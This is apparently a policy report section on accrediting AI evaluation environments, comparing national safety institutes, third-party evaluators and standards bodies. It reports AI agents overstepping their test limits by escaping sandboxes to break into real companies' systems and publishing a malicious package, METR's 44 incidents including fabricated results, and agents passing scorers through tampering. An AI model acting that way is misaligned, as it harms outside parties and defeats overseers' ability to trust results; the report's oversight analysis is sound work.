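The network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, while UK AISI was getting ready to run the tests that went wrong. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is a guide for third-party evaluators that use existing tests and have software grade the answers. Much of it concerns measurement, such as choosing a suitable test and reporting uncertainty. Several recommendations also bear on the environment:

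- Keep full logs, including what the model received, what it produced and how it interacted with the environment.
- Record the versions of the model and the evaluation code, along with the settings.
- Turn off internet access where the test doesn't need it, and set up sandboxes carefully.
- Begin with small runs to check that the test works, and read transcripts to look for cheating.
- State whether the model's safeguards were on or off, and why.

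Applying these to the billing test would give an accreditor useful records. An accreditor using them would also have questioned the open internet access in UK AISI's cyber range, although the institute could have answered that the test needed it.

The document does not cover tests of agents, which include both the billing test and the cyber range. It says such tests raise further issues, such as how to configure the sandbox, and refers readers to other work on those issues, including CAISI's draft on automated benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will focus on agents next.

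The network's document also does not require outside inspection. It says that good documentation supports external review and that badly organised runs can produce conclusions third parties cannot verify, but the evaluator decides whether to invite outside reviewers. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, an earlier statement of the network's agreed principles, says evaluators should be transparent enough for others to repeat their work. An outsider who repeated a test in a new environment could catch a wrong score, but might learn little about whether the original environment was safe.

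CAISI had released its draft for public comment by February 2026. The network's document treats the draft as the fuller guide on several subjects, including how to get a model's best performance and how to write evaluation code. CAISI's mandate is to produce guidelines and support voluntary standards, so the draft could not require testers to admit an inspector. Another body would have to turn its recommendations into requirements and check whether testers met them.

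### Access that others can withdraw

UK AISI's voluntary agreements work only while developers choose to cooperate. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Only selected American organisations could use the model at the time. Ticong notes that Anthropic had let UK AISI test the previous model, Mythos 5, while access to that model was similarly restricted, and that UK AISI had published its report on Mythos 5's behaviour only weeks earlier.

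Nothing in these accounts shows that Anthropic was punishing the institute, though the timing looks awkward. The US government's actions may be a better explanation. In June, it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, which forced the company to suspend access until the government lifted them. Reports in September said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it had reviewed them, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

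By October, UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. He added that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

An institute that lost access to the newest model could still read the billing test's scorer, examine its network rules and inspect the logs, but it could not attack the environment with that model. If it had certified the billing environment against Mythos 5 and then could not obtain Mythos 5.1, the certificate ought to lapse or exclude the new model. The companies most affected might then complain about the gap, even though one of them had created it.

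A dependent accreditor may also become cautious without anyone threatening it. Staff who expect to ask Anthropic for its next model in three months have a reason to hesitate before failing Anthropic's environment today. UK AISI's August report, which attributed 17 of the 19 actions to one company's model, is evidence that the institute will publish unwelcome findings. It would have to keep doing so after seeing that it can lose access.

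### Ministers, budgets and too many roles

A publicly funded institute does not depend on its clients for money, but it does depend on a government. NIST says that CAISI's part in the international network aims to promote innovation, "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence, and that CAISI will advocate for US interests. These aims are ordinary for a government body, but they would be awkward for an accreditor that had to fail an American company's environment or pass a Chinese company's.

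Britain has less reason to protect domestic companies, because it has no major AI developer of its own. But its government wants a leading role in managing AI risks, and a scandal at UK AISI would damage that ambition. Ministers could also change the institute's priorities, which is a problem because an accreditor's customers need to know that its requirements will still apply after an election. The government has already renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the international network of these institutes has also dropped "safety" from its name.

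Government institutes also have limited capacity. METR and Redwood's summer pilot at OpenAI took six person-weeks. If UK AISI assigned 10 of its 100 or so staff to similar inspections, and each worked 44 weeks a year, they could complete about 73 a year. If every environment needed a full inspection for each of six new leading models a year, the same team could keep only about 12 environments certified. Repeat inspections would probably be quicker. CAISI has a smaller budget and would struggle to keep even that many certified.

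UK AISI also has too many roles already. It created Inspect, runs its own tests and coordinates the network that writes guidance for other testers. The network's document sensibly recommends using software such as Inspect, because shared frameworks reduce errors and make results easier to repeat. But if UK AISI became an accreditor too, it could be asked to certify a private tester that was using Inspect and following guidance UK AISI had helped to write.

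The July incident shows how this could go wrong. UK AISI regarded open internet access as normal for hacking tests. If it had been accrediting other testers in June, it would have found it difficult to fail one for allowing the same access. After the incident, it would have had to decide whether to suspend their certificates while explaining why it had approved that access.

### Separating the tester from the judge

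One remedy is to have different people run tests and decide on certificates. UK AISI could set up an inspection team with its own budget, but if both teams answered to the same director, the inspectors would score only 1 out of 3 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. An accreditor outside the institute would score higher, but to reach 3 it would need enforceable rights of access, which would probably require a law. The EU has some legal powers over developers, but UK AISI has none.

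The institute could still supply what the accreditor lacked. For the billing test, UK AISI might run an unfiltered model against the environment for an agreed number of attempts and send the complete record to the accreditor, which would decide whether the result met the standard. The accreditor would also choose some of the attacks and hire its own specialists for part of the work, so that it would not automatically miss whatever UK AISI missed.

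If UK AISI wanted a certificate for its own cyber range, it would apply like any other applicant. It would have to withdraw completely from assessing that application, including from running the attacks.

### Review by another country's institute

Institutes could also inspect each other, as accreditation bodies already do. For instance, CAISI could have sent two people to London before the July tests to check the network settings, ask who was watching the runs, compare the prompts with the intended solutions and read a few early transcripts. They would not have needed the newest model to find that agents could reach the open internet and that nobody was watching live.

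Some of the groundwork for such reviews exists. UK AISI and CAISI have written a joint paper on analysing evaluation logs, so each should be able to read the other's records, and the network gives its members a place to agree on a procedure. However, the network's best-practice document doesn't provide for these reviews, and according to Raconteur, OpenAI and Anthropic have both objected to the lack of standardisation between the two institutes' tests.

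Peers may also make the same mistakes. CAISI uses Inspect, and if it also regarded open internet access as normal, its visiting reviewers might have written a favourable report. A reviewer from an institute that used different software, or an inspector from outside AI testing, would be more likely to question that choice.

Reciprocity could also make reviewers lenient, because the institute they review this year may review theirs next year. The network could reduce that temptation by assigning reviewers itself and avoiding direct swaps. For example, if Canada reviewed Britain, Britain would not review Canada.

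Secrets would be harder to handle. A cyber range may contain attacks that its owner does not want to show even to an ally. Its logs may reveal how an unreleased model behaves, so sharing them might require the developer's consent. The Canadian institute argues in a paper for the network that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods while withholding dangerous details. A reviewer could likewise publish whether the range's network rules worked and leave out the attacks used to test them.

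Governments could still interfere. If the US government can ask companies to keep a model from British testers, it can also tell CAISI not to show those testers its logs. Mutual review would work best for environments that don't depend on the most sensitive models. That limit would exclude some of the most dangerous tests.

### The six questions, put to the institutes

| Question | A national institute checks a developer or tester | Another country's institute checks the national one |
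|---|---|---|
| Who selects the checker? | Under voluntary arrangements, whoever wants the certificate. A law could give the choice to a government | The institute under review, unless the network assigns someone |
| Who pays it? | Its own government | The reviewer's government |
| Who can cut off its access? | The developer, and for UK AISI in practice also the US government | The institute under review, either government, and perhaps the developer |
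| Did it build, or does it run, what it checks? | UK AISI helps to maintain Inspect and runs similar tests | Usually not, though both may use Inspect |
| Who controls publication? | The institute and its government, within any terms agreed with developers | Both institutes would have to agree terms |
| Who checks the checker? | Ministers and parliaments, with no regular technical inspection | The network could, but has no procedure for it |

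The institute's funding makes it more independent than a private firm could usually be. Its record on publication is harder to judge. Its August report named the models and described what they did, but Raconteur found only two detailed evaluations of named models among UK AISI's publications, while results for 22 others were anonymous. Anonymity may be reasonable in exchange for access, but it would not work for a certificate, which has to name the environment and the models.

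Ministers could improve some of these answers without a new law. They could publish the terms on which developers grant access, with security details removed, so that outsiders would know what a company may withhold and what UK AISI may say about it. They could also ask outside inspectors to examine the cyber ranges that reopened in October, and let them publish their findings before UK AISI offers to inspect anyone else's.

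## Third-party evaluators as accreditors

UK AISI asked METR, a Californian non-profit with fewer than 50 full-time staff, for an outside review of its July incident. Anthropic and OpenAI have also turned to METR after their own incidents. Third-party evaluators are an obvious choice of accreditor because they have many of the skills and some of the access the job requires. But they depend on developers more than a government institute does, and in 2026 one of them supplied the environments from which models made by four developers attacked real companies.

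### A small field

Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, told NPR that only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide. CNBC describes the small ones, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, as mostly non-profits. Others are companies. Irregular, based in Tel Aviv, tests how well models can hack into simulated networks, and Vals AI builds benchmarks for industry-specific tasks. Large accounting and consulting firms such as Accenture have also begun evaluation work.

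METR has had unusually wide access to AI developers' models, so few outsiders can know as much about how agents misbehave in practice. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (METR's *Progress Report*, 2026). The risk report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by escaping sandboxes and fabricating results (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*).

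### Running, inspecting and accrediting

An evaluator could do three jobs. It could run tests. It could inspect an environment that someone else built, by reading the code and logs and checking the network. Or it could accredit the environment, with the power to refuse or suspend approval.

Third-party evaluators mostly test models themselves, but they sometimes review a developer's tests. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, for example, it tested how dangerous someone could make them through further training. Repeating that work would have been expensive, so OpenAI invited outside assessors to review its methods and results. Over several weeks, it shared records of its runs and collected their recommendations. A developer can reject such recommendations, but it could not overrule an accreditor that refused accreditation.

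Inspection can also be fairly shallow. In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" to answer. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. A checklist is reasonable when access is limited, but it relies on the developer being right about its own systems. A developer could tell an inspector in good faith that the billing test's sandbox had no internet connection when it did have one, which is what Anthropic told its own models.

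An evaluator that both ran tests and accredited them would also be judging many of its competitors. It might fail them to win their customers, or treat its own way of building environments as the standard. Inspecting environments would conflict less with accrediting them, as long as the evaluator didn't build the environment or advise on its design.

### Irregular's tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the company's models did after they reached the open internet from Irregular's environment. The tests that went wrong were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden information.

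In one exercise, Irregular gave the fictional target the name of a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company instead and broke into a database. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found made-up instructions telling employees to install a software package that didn't exist. It published a malicious package under that name in the public registry for Python software, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. In the third, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded the company was real.

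Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abort its task. The first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that turned out to have internet access. The same partner had built all four tests, so some of its environments had been open to the internet for about six months before anyone noticed.

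| Developer | What its models did outside the test | How the developer found out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Attacked real systems in seven runs across four incidents | It reviewed its own transcripts from 23 July |
| OpenAI | Broke into a real website that shared the fictional target's name | Irregular told it on 29 July |
| Google | Broke into three companies' systems in May | Irregular told it in late July |
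| Meta | Exploited a weakness at one company | Meta has not published a full account |

Google confirmed its incidents in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used login details from public repositories in the other two (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google said the model stopped each time it detected that it was in a real company's systems, and that the incidents did not warrant disclosure because the model did no damage. Outside observers disagreed and called the incidents a serious containment failure (The Tribune, *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*).

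There is little dispute about who built the environments. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its engineers designed the scenario that used the real website's name, and that they chose the name. They normally check that such names are not in use, but missed this one. In Anthropic's case, Anthropic wrote the prompt, which told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where they could look for the flag.

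It is much less clear who should have checked the connection. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and says neither company knew the machines were online. It also says either company could have reduced the risk by reviewing transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. ComplexDiscovery notes that the contract terms are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone had formally agreed to check the connection.

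Several other points remain unsettled:

- The original intention. Irregular says it made internet access available unintentionally. But a source told Sabin that such tests typically had internet access, and that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.
- The number of faulty scenarios. Irregular traces the issue to a single scenario. Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different one. Irregular may mean only the scenario with the real website's name, but that would leave the malicious package unexplained.
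- The models' share of the blame. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. It now says that its models reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real and acted recklessly. Irregular doesn't think that the incident with the shared name reveals anything notable about any particular model, and Google says that Gemini acted appropriately.
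- Meta's incident. The Information reported that Meta's model had altered the affected company's internal environment, which Meta has not confirmed.

Irregular says that the incidents were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and because the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity anyway. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, an inspector who read 10,000 random transcripts would have about a 37% chance of seeing no incidents. But an inspector who tried to reach an outside address from each machine before the test began would have found the open connection in minutes, without reading any transcripts.

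Irregular also says that it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which involves at least thousands of simulations. It doesn't blame the deadline for the mistake, but an evaluator working at that speed has little time to recheck its own environments. An accreditor could check them beforehand, when no model release depends on the result.

With no accreditor, developers have begun to set the rules themselves. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt the practices listed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By default, evaluators must cut off internet access and verify this before every evaluation. They must also have the model try to escape under close supervision, confirm that each challenge is solvable, state what is out of bounds, and monitor runs live. Irregular has gone further and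 cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new containment process, according to a source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

Anthropic's rules would make a good first draft of an accreditor's requirements. But under this arrangement, the developer decides whether its evaluators are fit to evaluate it. An evaluator that worked for four developers might also have to satisfy four sets of rules, and the public still wouldn't know from them whether its environments were sound.

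### Who funds the evaluators

In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to CNBC. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because commitments can cover several years, but METR can clearly afford to turn down a developer's fee. It took no fee from OpenAI for its review of the Hugging Face incident.

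Evaluation companies rely on investors and customers. Vals AI announced a $40 million funding round in August and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year. Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025, at a reported valuation of $450 million. Investors who put in that much expect growth, but very few companies build models as advanced as the ones Irregular tests. If a firm earned equal fees from four developers, losing one would cost it a quarter of its income. A laboratory that tests coffee pots for hundreds of manufacturers can upset one of them without risking much of its income.

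Large consulting firms have many other clients, but this creates a different conflict of interest. Anthropic is paying Accenture to assess it from the inside, while Accenture also has a partnership with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies. Accenture could lose far more from damage to that partnership than from a cancelled assessment. Anthropic says that in the long term, funding for evaluators should come from pooled or government sources.

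Donations have drawbacks too. A foundation worried about AI may be more inclined to fund evaluators that find alarming behaviour, which could make an accreditor too quick to fail an environment. Excessive strictness would be less dangerous for outsiders than leniency, but still unfair to the applicant.

### What developers provide besides fees

METR doesn't charge developers, but it relies on them for access to unreleased models and for some free computing power when it uses their products. It has disclosed that both give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on two new laws about AI auditors, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*).

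A developer can also limit an evaluation by allowing little time for it. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio received four and reduced the scope of its assessment. According to the voluntary AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

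SecureBio deserves credit for publishing these terms, but it still accepted them. An accreditor in the same position could rerun the known attacks on the billing test in four days and skip the slow search for new ones. Its certificate would look much like one based on a full search unless it stated how long the search had lasted.

Developers also influence what evaluators publish. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating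 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up.

None of this shows that METR has softened a finding, and its list of 44 incidents was unflattering to the developers. But readers can't see criticisms an evaluator decided not to make. Paying evaluators from a neutral fund would not change this if developers could still choose which evaluators got access to their next model.

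### Reviewing each other's environments

Evaluators could check each other. If one had built the billing test, another could read its code, choose some runs from the logs, attack the environment with an agreed model and publish a report alongside the builder's reply. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, has suggested a simpler approach, in which evaluators share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work. She thinks this would encourage more thorough reviews.

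METR's investigation of Anthropic's four incidents comes close to such a review, because another evaluator built the tests. METR initially has eight weeks and wide access to transcripts, and it can interview Anthropic employees, who may share confidential information. This should help it explain what the models did. It would also need access to Irregular's configuration records and engineers to establish why the environments were online, but the access Anthropic describes covers only Anthropic's own records and staff.

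The two evaluators also have nearly the same clients. METR has run pilot projects with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and Irregular has tested models for the first four. Those companies might prefer a report that blamed Irregular to one that blamed them for failing to check. A reviewer without such ties would be hard to find, because there are only five major developers, and any two evaluators that each work with three of them must share at least one.

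Personal ties are common too. METR shares a research centre, Constellation, with some AI company staff. It has disclosed that some people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company staff, and it recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers. If two evaluators also depended on the same foundation, each might hesitate to publish something that could make the other lose its grant.

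Reviewers from outside the field would have fewer of these ties, and fewer of the shared assumptions that let UK AISI treat open internet access as normal. A network engineer from a bank or a hospital could check whether a machine can reach the internet, or whether a fictional company's name belongs to a real one, without knowing anything about AI or depending on Anthropic for future work. AI evaluators could then concentrate on the scorer and on attacks that only a capable agent would find.

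### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on who should choose and pay a checker comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state required plants that could pollute heavily to have regular environmental audits, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator that tested a different system.

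The trial covered 473 plants. Roughly half kept the old system, and the rest had the following changes:

- Random assignment. The plant could no longer choose its auditor.
- Central payment. Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool, so a plant could not withhold payment over a bad report.
- Back-checks. Independent technical staff repeated some of the auditors' measurements soon after their visits.
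- Pay for accuracy. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Changing the auditors' incentives also led plants to cut emissions modestly, by about 0.21 standard deviations, with no change in the pollution limits.

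The result supports the suspicion that checkers become lenient when the people they check can choose and pay them, but nobody has measured whether AI evaluators are nearly as unreliable as Gujarat's auditors were. The trial also tested the changes mainly as a package, so a fund that paid evaluators but let developers choose them would be copying only part of it.

Other differences make the Gujarat system harder to transfer to AI. The law required the audits in Gujarat, and the regulator could punish a plant that polluted too much, whereas an AI developer can usually turn away an evaluator it doesn't like. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to assign at random, while the AI field has a handful of major developers and a few dozen evaluators, many of which could not attack a sandbox.

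Back-checking is the hardest part to copy. A second person can measure the same chimney and compare the two readings. But if a second accreditor finds a flaw in the billing test that the first one missed, the first may have been careless or lenient, or the second may just have been lucky or had a stronger model. Using the same model, budget and version of the environment would make the comparison fairer, but luck would still affect the result.

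### Drawing an accreditor from a pool

A manager independent of the developers could keep a list of qualified accreditors and draw one at random for each environment. Each accreditor would first declare its clients, donors and recent employers, and the manager would exclude anyone who had built the environment or had a serious conflict of interest. The applicant could object to a choice for a stated reason, such as security, but not just because it disliked the accreditor.

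Exclusions would quickly shrink the pool. If 12 organisations qualified and eight of them worked with the applicant, only four would be left in the draw, and a developer could easily stay friendly with all four. The manager might do better to accept some past connections, publish them and pair the evaluator with an engineer from another industry.

Developers and testing firms would pay into a common fund, which would pay the accreditor a fixed fee regardless of its verdict. The fee would have to cover a proper search for new attacks, because a low flat fee would reward accreditors for rushing.

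Planted faults could replace Gujarat's repeated measurements. The manager would occasionally submit an environment with a known fault, such as a billing test whose sandbox could reach the open internet, and record whether the accreditor found it. Suppose a careful accreditor finds 90% of such faults and a careless one finds half. If each were given five, and the manager investigated any accreditor that missed two or more, the careless one would have about an 81% chance of being investigated and the careful one about 8%. The faults would have to resemble real ones, and the accreditor must not know which environments contain them.

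The pool would change most of the answers to the six questions, though not the one about access.

| Question | Evaluator that a developer hires | Evaluator that donors fund | Accreditor from a pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the checker? | The developer | Usually the developer, by granting access | The pool's manager, at random |
| Who pays it? | The developer | Donors, though developers may provide free computing | A common fund, at a fixed rate |
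| Who can cut off its access? | The developer | The developer | The developer, unless a contract or law prevents it |
| Did it build, or does it run, what it checks? | Sometimes. Irregular built the environments that failed | Usually not, but it may run similar tests | No, if the manager enforces the exclusions |
| Who controls publication? | It depends on the contract | The evaluator, within the developer's redactions | The accreditor, under the pool's rules |
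| Who checks the checker? | Its clients, under rules such as Anthropic's | Mostly readers, who may see only a redacted report | The manager, using planted faults. Someone would still have to check the manager |

Without a law, developers would have to agree in advance to give the same access to any accreditor drawn from the pool. A developer that broke the agreement would lose its certificates, which would matter only if customers or governments asked for them.

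The pool could begin with environments that accreditors can test without a developer's permission. Many popular benchmarks are public, and accreditors could attack them with models that anyone can use. Wang and colleagues' work suggests that they would find many faults. The manager could meanwhile measure how often each accreditor missed a planted fault, so that developers could see the accreditors' track records before admitting any of them.

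## Standards bodies and national accreditation bodies

The national accreditation bodies that assess testing laboratories already check each other, whereas drawing accreditors from a pool would leave the pool's manager unchecked. They don't build AI models, and few of their clients work in AI. But they assess laboratories against agreed methods, and there is no agreed method yet for measuring whether an environment resists tampering.

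### Who writes the standards and who applies them

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write international standards and share a committee on AI. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. NIST mostly supplies research and draft text, though one of its programmes also accredits laboratories.

Accreditation bodies apply the standards. Britain has UKAS, France has Cofrac, and the United States has several, including ANAB and A2LA. An American laboratory that expects one body to be strict can therefore apply to another, while a British or French laboratory has no domestic alternative.

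Cofrac's *Testing (excluding medical examinations)* explains that each kind of work has its own standard. Four of these standards could apply to the billing test.

| Work | Standard for the organisation doing it |
|---|---|
| Running the test and reporting the score | ISO/IEC 17025 (testing) |
| Examining the sandbox and scorer | ISO/IEC 17020 (inspection) |
| Certifying the environment | ISO/IEC 17065 (certification of products, processes and services) |
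| Sending the same environments to several laboratories and comparing their verdicts | ISO/IEC 17043 (proficiency testing) |

Most AI evaluators do the work in the top row. When a laboratory runs its own environment, ISO/IEC 17025 treats the environment as part of the laboratory's equipment and methods. Assessors would look at how the laboratory checks its environments and might examine the billing test as an example, but they would not certify the test itself.

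### What ISO/IEC 17025 would ask of an AI laboratory

ISO/IEC 17025 covers the competence, impartiality and consistent operation of laboratories of any size, according to ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17025 Testing Laboratory Accreditation*. A laboratory applies, submits its documents, is assessed and corrects any faults before the accreditation body decides whether to accredit it.

An accredited laboratory has to identify and address pressures that could bias its work, but it does not have to be a separate company. Many manufacturers run their own accredited laboratories. OpenAI could seek accreditation for its in-house testing team, so a customer who assumes an accredited laboratory is independent could be wrong.

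The laboratory must also show that its methods measure what it says they measure. In a July 2026 article on automated testing, A2LA gives the example of a machine that stretches plastic samples. American and international methods calculate stiffness differently, so the machine can work properly while its software computes the wrong quantity for the reported test. A billing scorer that accepts any report it finds in the agent's sandbox has a similar fault, because it checks that a report exists rather than that the program works.

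A2LA also worries about technicians who know how to operate the software but don't understand the underlying equipment. Someone in the laboratory has to understand what a strange result means. In an AI laboratory, that person would need to know, for example, that a configuration file written to limit memory can also restore internet access.

Between full calibrations, laboratories make intermediate checks where they need them to stay confident in their equipment, and they decide how often. Separate checks cover the whole test system, and laboratories must record the results so that trends are visible. A2LA describes automated radio equipment that corrects itself without saving any data, so there are no past results to review. An AI laboratory would meet both requirements if it tried to reach a forbidden address before every run and kept each result.

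### Uncertainty, and the limits of agreement

ISO/IEC 17025 calls for laboratories to evaluate the uncertainty of their measurements. Suppose an agent passes the billing test in 30 of 100 independent runs. The 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or 9 percentage points, so the laboratory would report 30% ± 9. This margin covers only random variation between runs. If five of the passes came from tampering, the rate of legitimate passes was 25%, and 10,000 more runs would shrink the margin without removing the error from tampering.

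*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that tests of agents routinely overstate their precision in this way. It considers a result incomplete unless the tester also reports how well graders agree, how closely the simulation matches reality, and why the metric is suitable.

Laboratories can compare results with a formula called the normalised error:

*E*ₙ = (*x*₁ − *x*₂) / √(*U*₁² + *U*₂²)

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two results, and *U*₁ and *U*₂ are their margins of uncertainty. An *E*ₙ between −1 and 1 counts as agreement. If a second laboratory found that the same agent passed 45% of 100 runs, with a margin of about 10 points, the absolute value of *E*ₙ would be about 1.1, and the two laboratories would have to find out why their results differ.

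The formula doesn't work for a verdict such as "this sandbox is secure", because there is no margin to enter. Cybersecurity laboratories already have this problem. *A Digitalized Quality-Management Framework and Automation-Ready Compliance Architecture for Cybersecurity Testing Laboratories* (2026) studies an accredited laboratory in Tunisia whose procedures used the normalised error even though its results were passes and fails. An assessment also usefully found that the laboratory had no plan to take part in comparisons with other laboratories, and that clients were in effect declaring their own compliance through checklists. METR's checklist for GPT-5 likewise relied on the developer's answers.

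The laboratory then adopted clearer rules for turning evidence into verdicts. An index of ambiguity fell from 0.976 to 0.049, and 37 inconclusive verdicts became passes. The study does not show that those passes were correct. It also covers only one laboratory, and at least one author is affiliated with that laboratory's company. An AI laboratory could make its own verdicts equally unambiguous by agreeing to accept weak evidence.

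Comparing laboratories' verdicts helps only if some of the environments are faulty, because a laboratory that approves everything will agree with a careful one whenever the environment is sound. The organiser, like the pool's manager, would therefore need environments with planted faults. Even then, laboratories that used the same attacking model might all miss the same fault.

Accreditation also has a scope, which lists the methods or kinds of test it covers. A laboratory accredited to measure radio signals cannot present a hacking test as accredited work. The same rule would stop an AI laboratory accredited only for multiple-choice tests from using that accreditation to promote its tests of agents, provided that customers read the scope.

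### Who checks UKAS and its counterparts

ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, bars them from offering the services they accredit, such as testing, and from advising the organisations they assess. UK AISI runs tests and helps maintain Inspect, so it would have to give up much of its work to comply.

Peers from other accreditation bodies check whether each body follows the standard. Two international organisations used to run this system: ILAC for laboratories and the IAF for most certifiers. The Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) took over from both on 1 January 2026, according to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*. ILAC says Global ACI will have a single mutual recognition arrangement covering the work of the previous two.

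Regional groups sit between Global ACI and the national bodies. APAC's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaces IAF and ILAC* describes APAC as the recognised group for the Asia-Pacific. IAAC's *international recognition* explains that a regional group assesses its members, and that the global organisation must recognise the group before its members' accreditations count internationally.

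UKAS sums up the aim as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". An AI laboratory could be assessed once, in London, instead of in every country where its clients operate. The arrangement would also spread mistakes, because other countries would have agreed in advance to accept UKAS's accreditation, even of a laboratory whose sandbox tests were too weak.

Peer review might not catch such a mistake. Visiting peers would examine UKAS's procedures, watch its assessors at work and ask how it chose its technical experts, but they probably wouldn't attack the laboratory's sandbox themselves. No one oversees Global ACI in the way that it oversees a regional group. This system is still much more developed than anything in AI evaluation, where METR's readers are the main check on METR.

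### Common Criteria, the closest working model

For decades, governments have certified the security of IT products such as smart cards and network equipment under a scheme called Common Criteria. Its criteria are also an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408.

1. The manufacturer writes a "security target", which names the exact version of the product, the threats it should withstand, the security functions it claims, and the conditions it assumes.
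2. A licensed laboratory examines the design, tests the functions and attacks the product.
3. A national certifier, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, reviews the laboratory's work and decides whether to issue a certificate.
4. Other countries in the scheme's recognition arrangement accept the certificate, up to a specified level of assurance.

For the billing test, the security target would list the ways an agent might cheat, a laboratory would try them, and a state body that had not done the testing would judge the results. UK AISI could not easily keep those two roles separate on its own.

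Under the scheme, laboratories also rate an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment it requires. A product may withstand attackers with "basic" resources but fail against those with "high" ones. An AI accreditor could adapt this scale by replacing a person's expertise and time with the model's name and token budget.

However, the ratings would go out of date. An attack that takes a skilled person a month today counts as difficult, but next year's model might manage it in an afternoon. The certificate would then overstate the resources needed to break the environment, even though the environment had not changed.

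Common Criteria certificates apply to particular versions of a product. The certifier can extend a certificate to cover a small change without a full evaluation, but the laboratory must re-evaluate the product after a major one. Full evaluations often take many months, so after a software patch, customers may have to choose between the certified version and the safer, patched one. A security update to Inspect might create the same problem under a similar scheme.

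Under the scheme, the manufacturer normally chooses and pays the laboratory, so the conflict of interest seen in Gujarat remains, though the national certifier sees every report. The manufacturer also has a large say in the assumptions behind the evaluation. If a security target for the billing test assumed that agents could not write to the tests' folder, the environment might earn a certificate that was accurate but useless to anyone whose agents could write there.

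Mutual recognition also excludes the most demanding evaluations, except among smaller groups of countries. When a product must resist a very capable attacker, governments evidently prefer to rely on their own evaluations or those of close partners. They may have the same preference for an environment that contains working cyberattacks.

### No reference method, and a subject that fights back

AI testing laboratories do not have the decades of shared attack methods that Common Criteria laboratories can draw on. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that the lack of technical standards for testing advanced capabilities makes assessors' results hard to compare, and that standards for accrediting assessors are at an early stage. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

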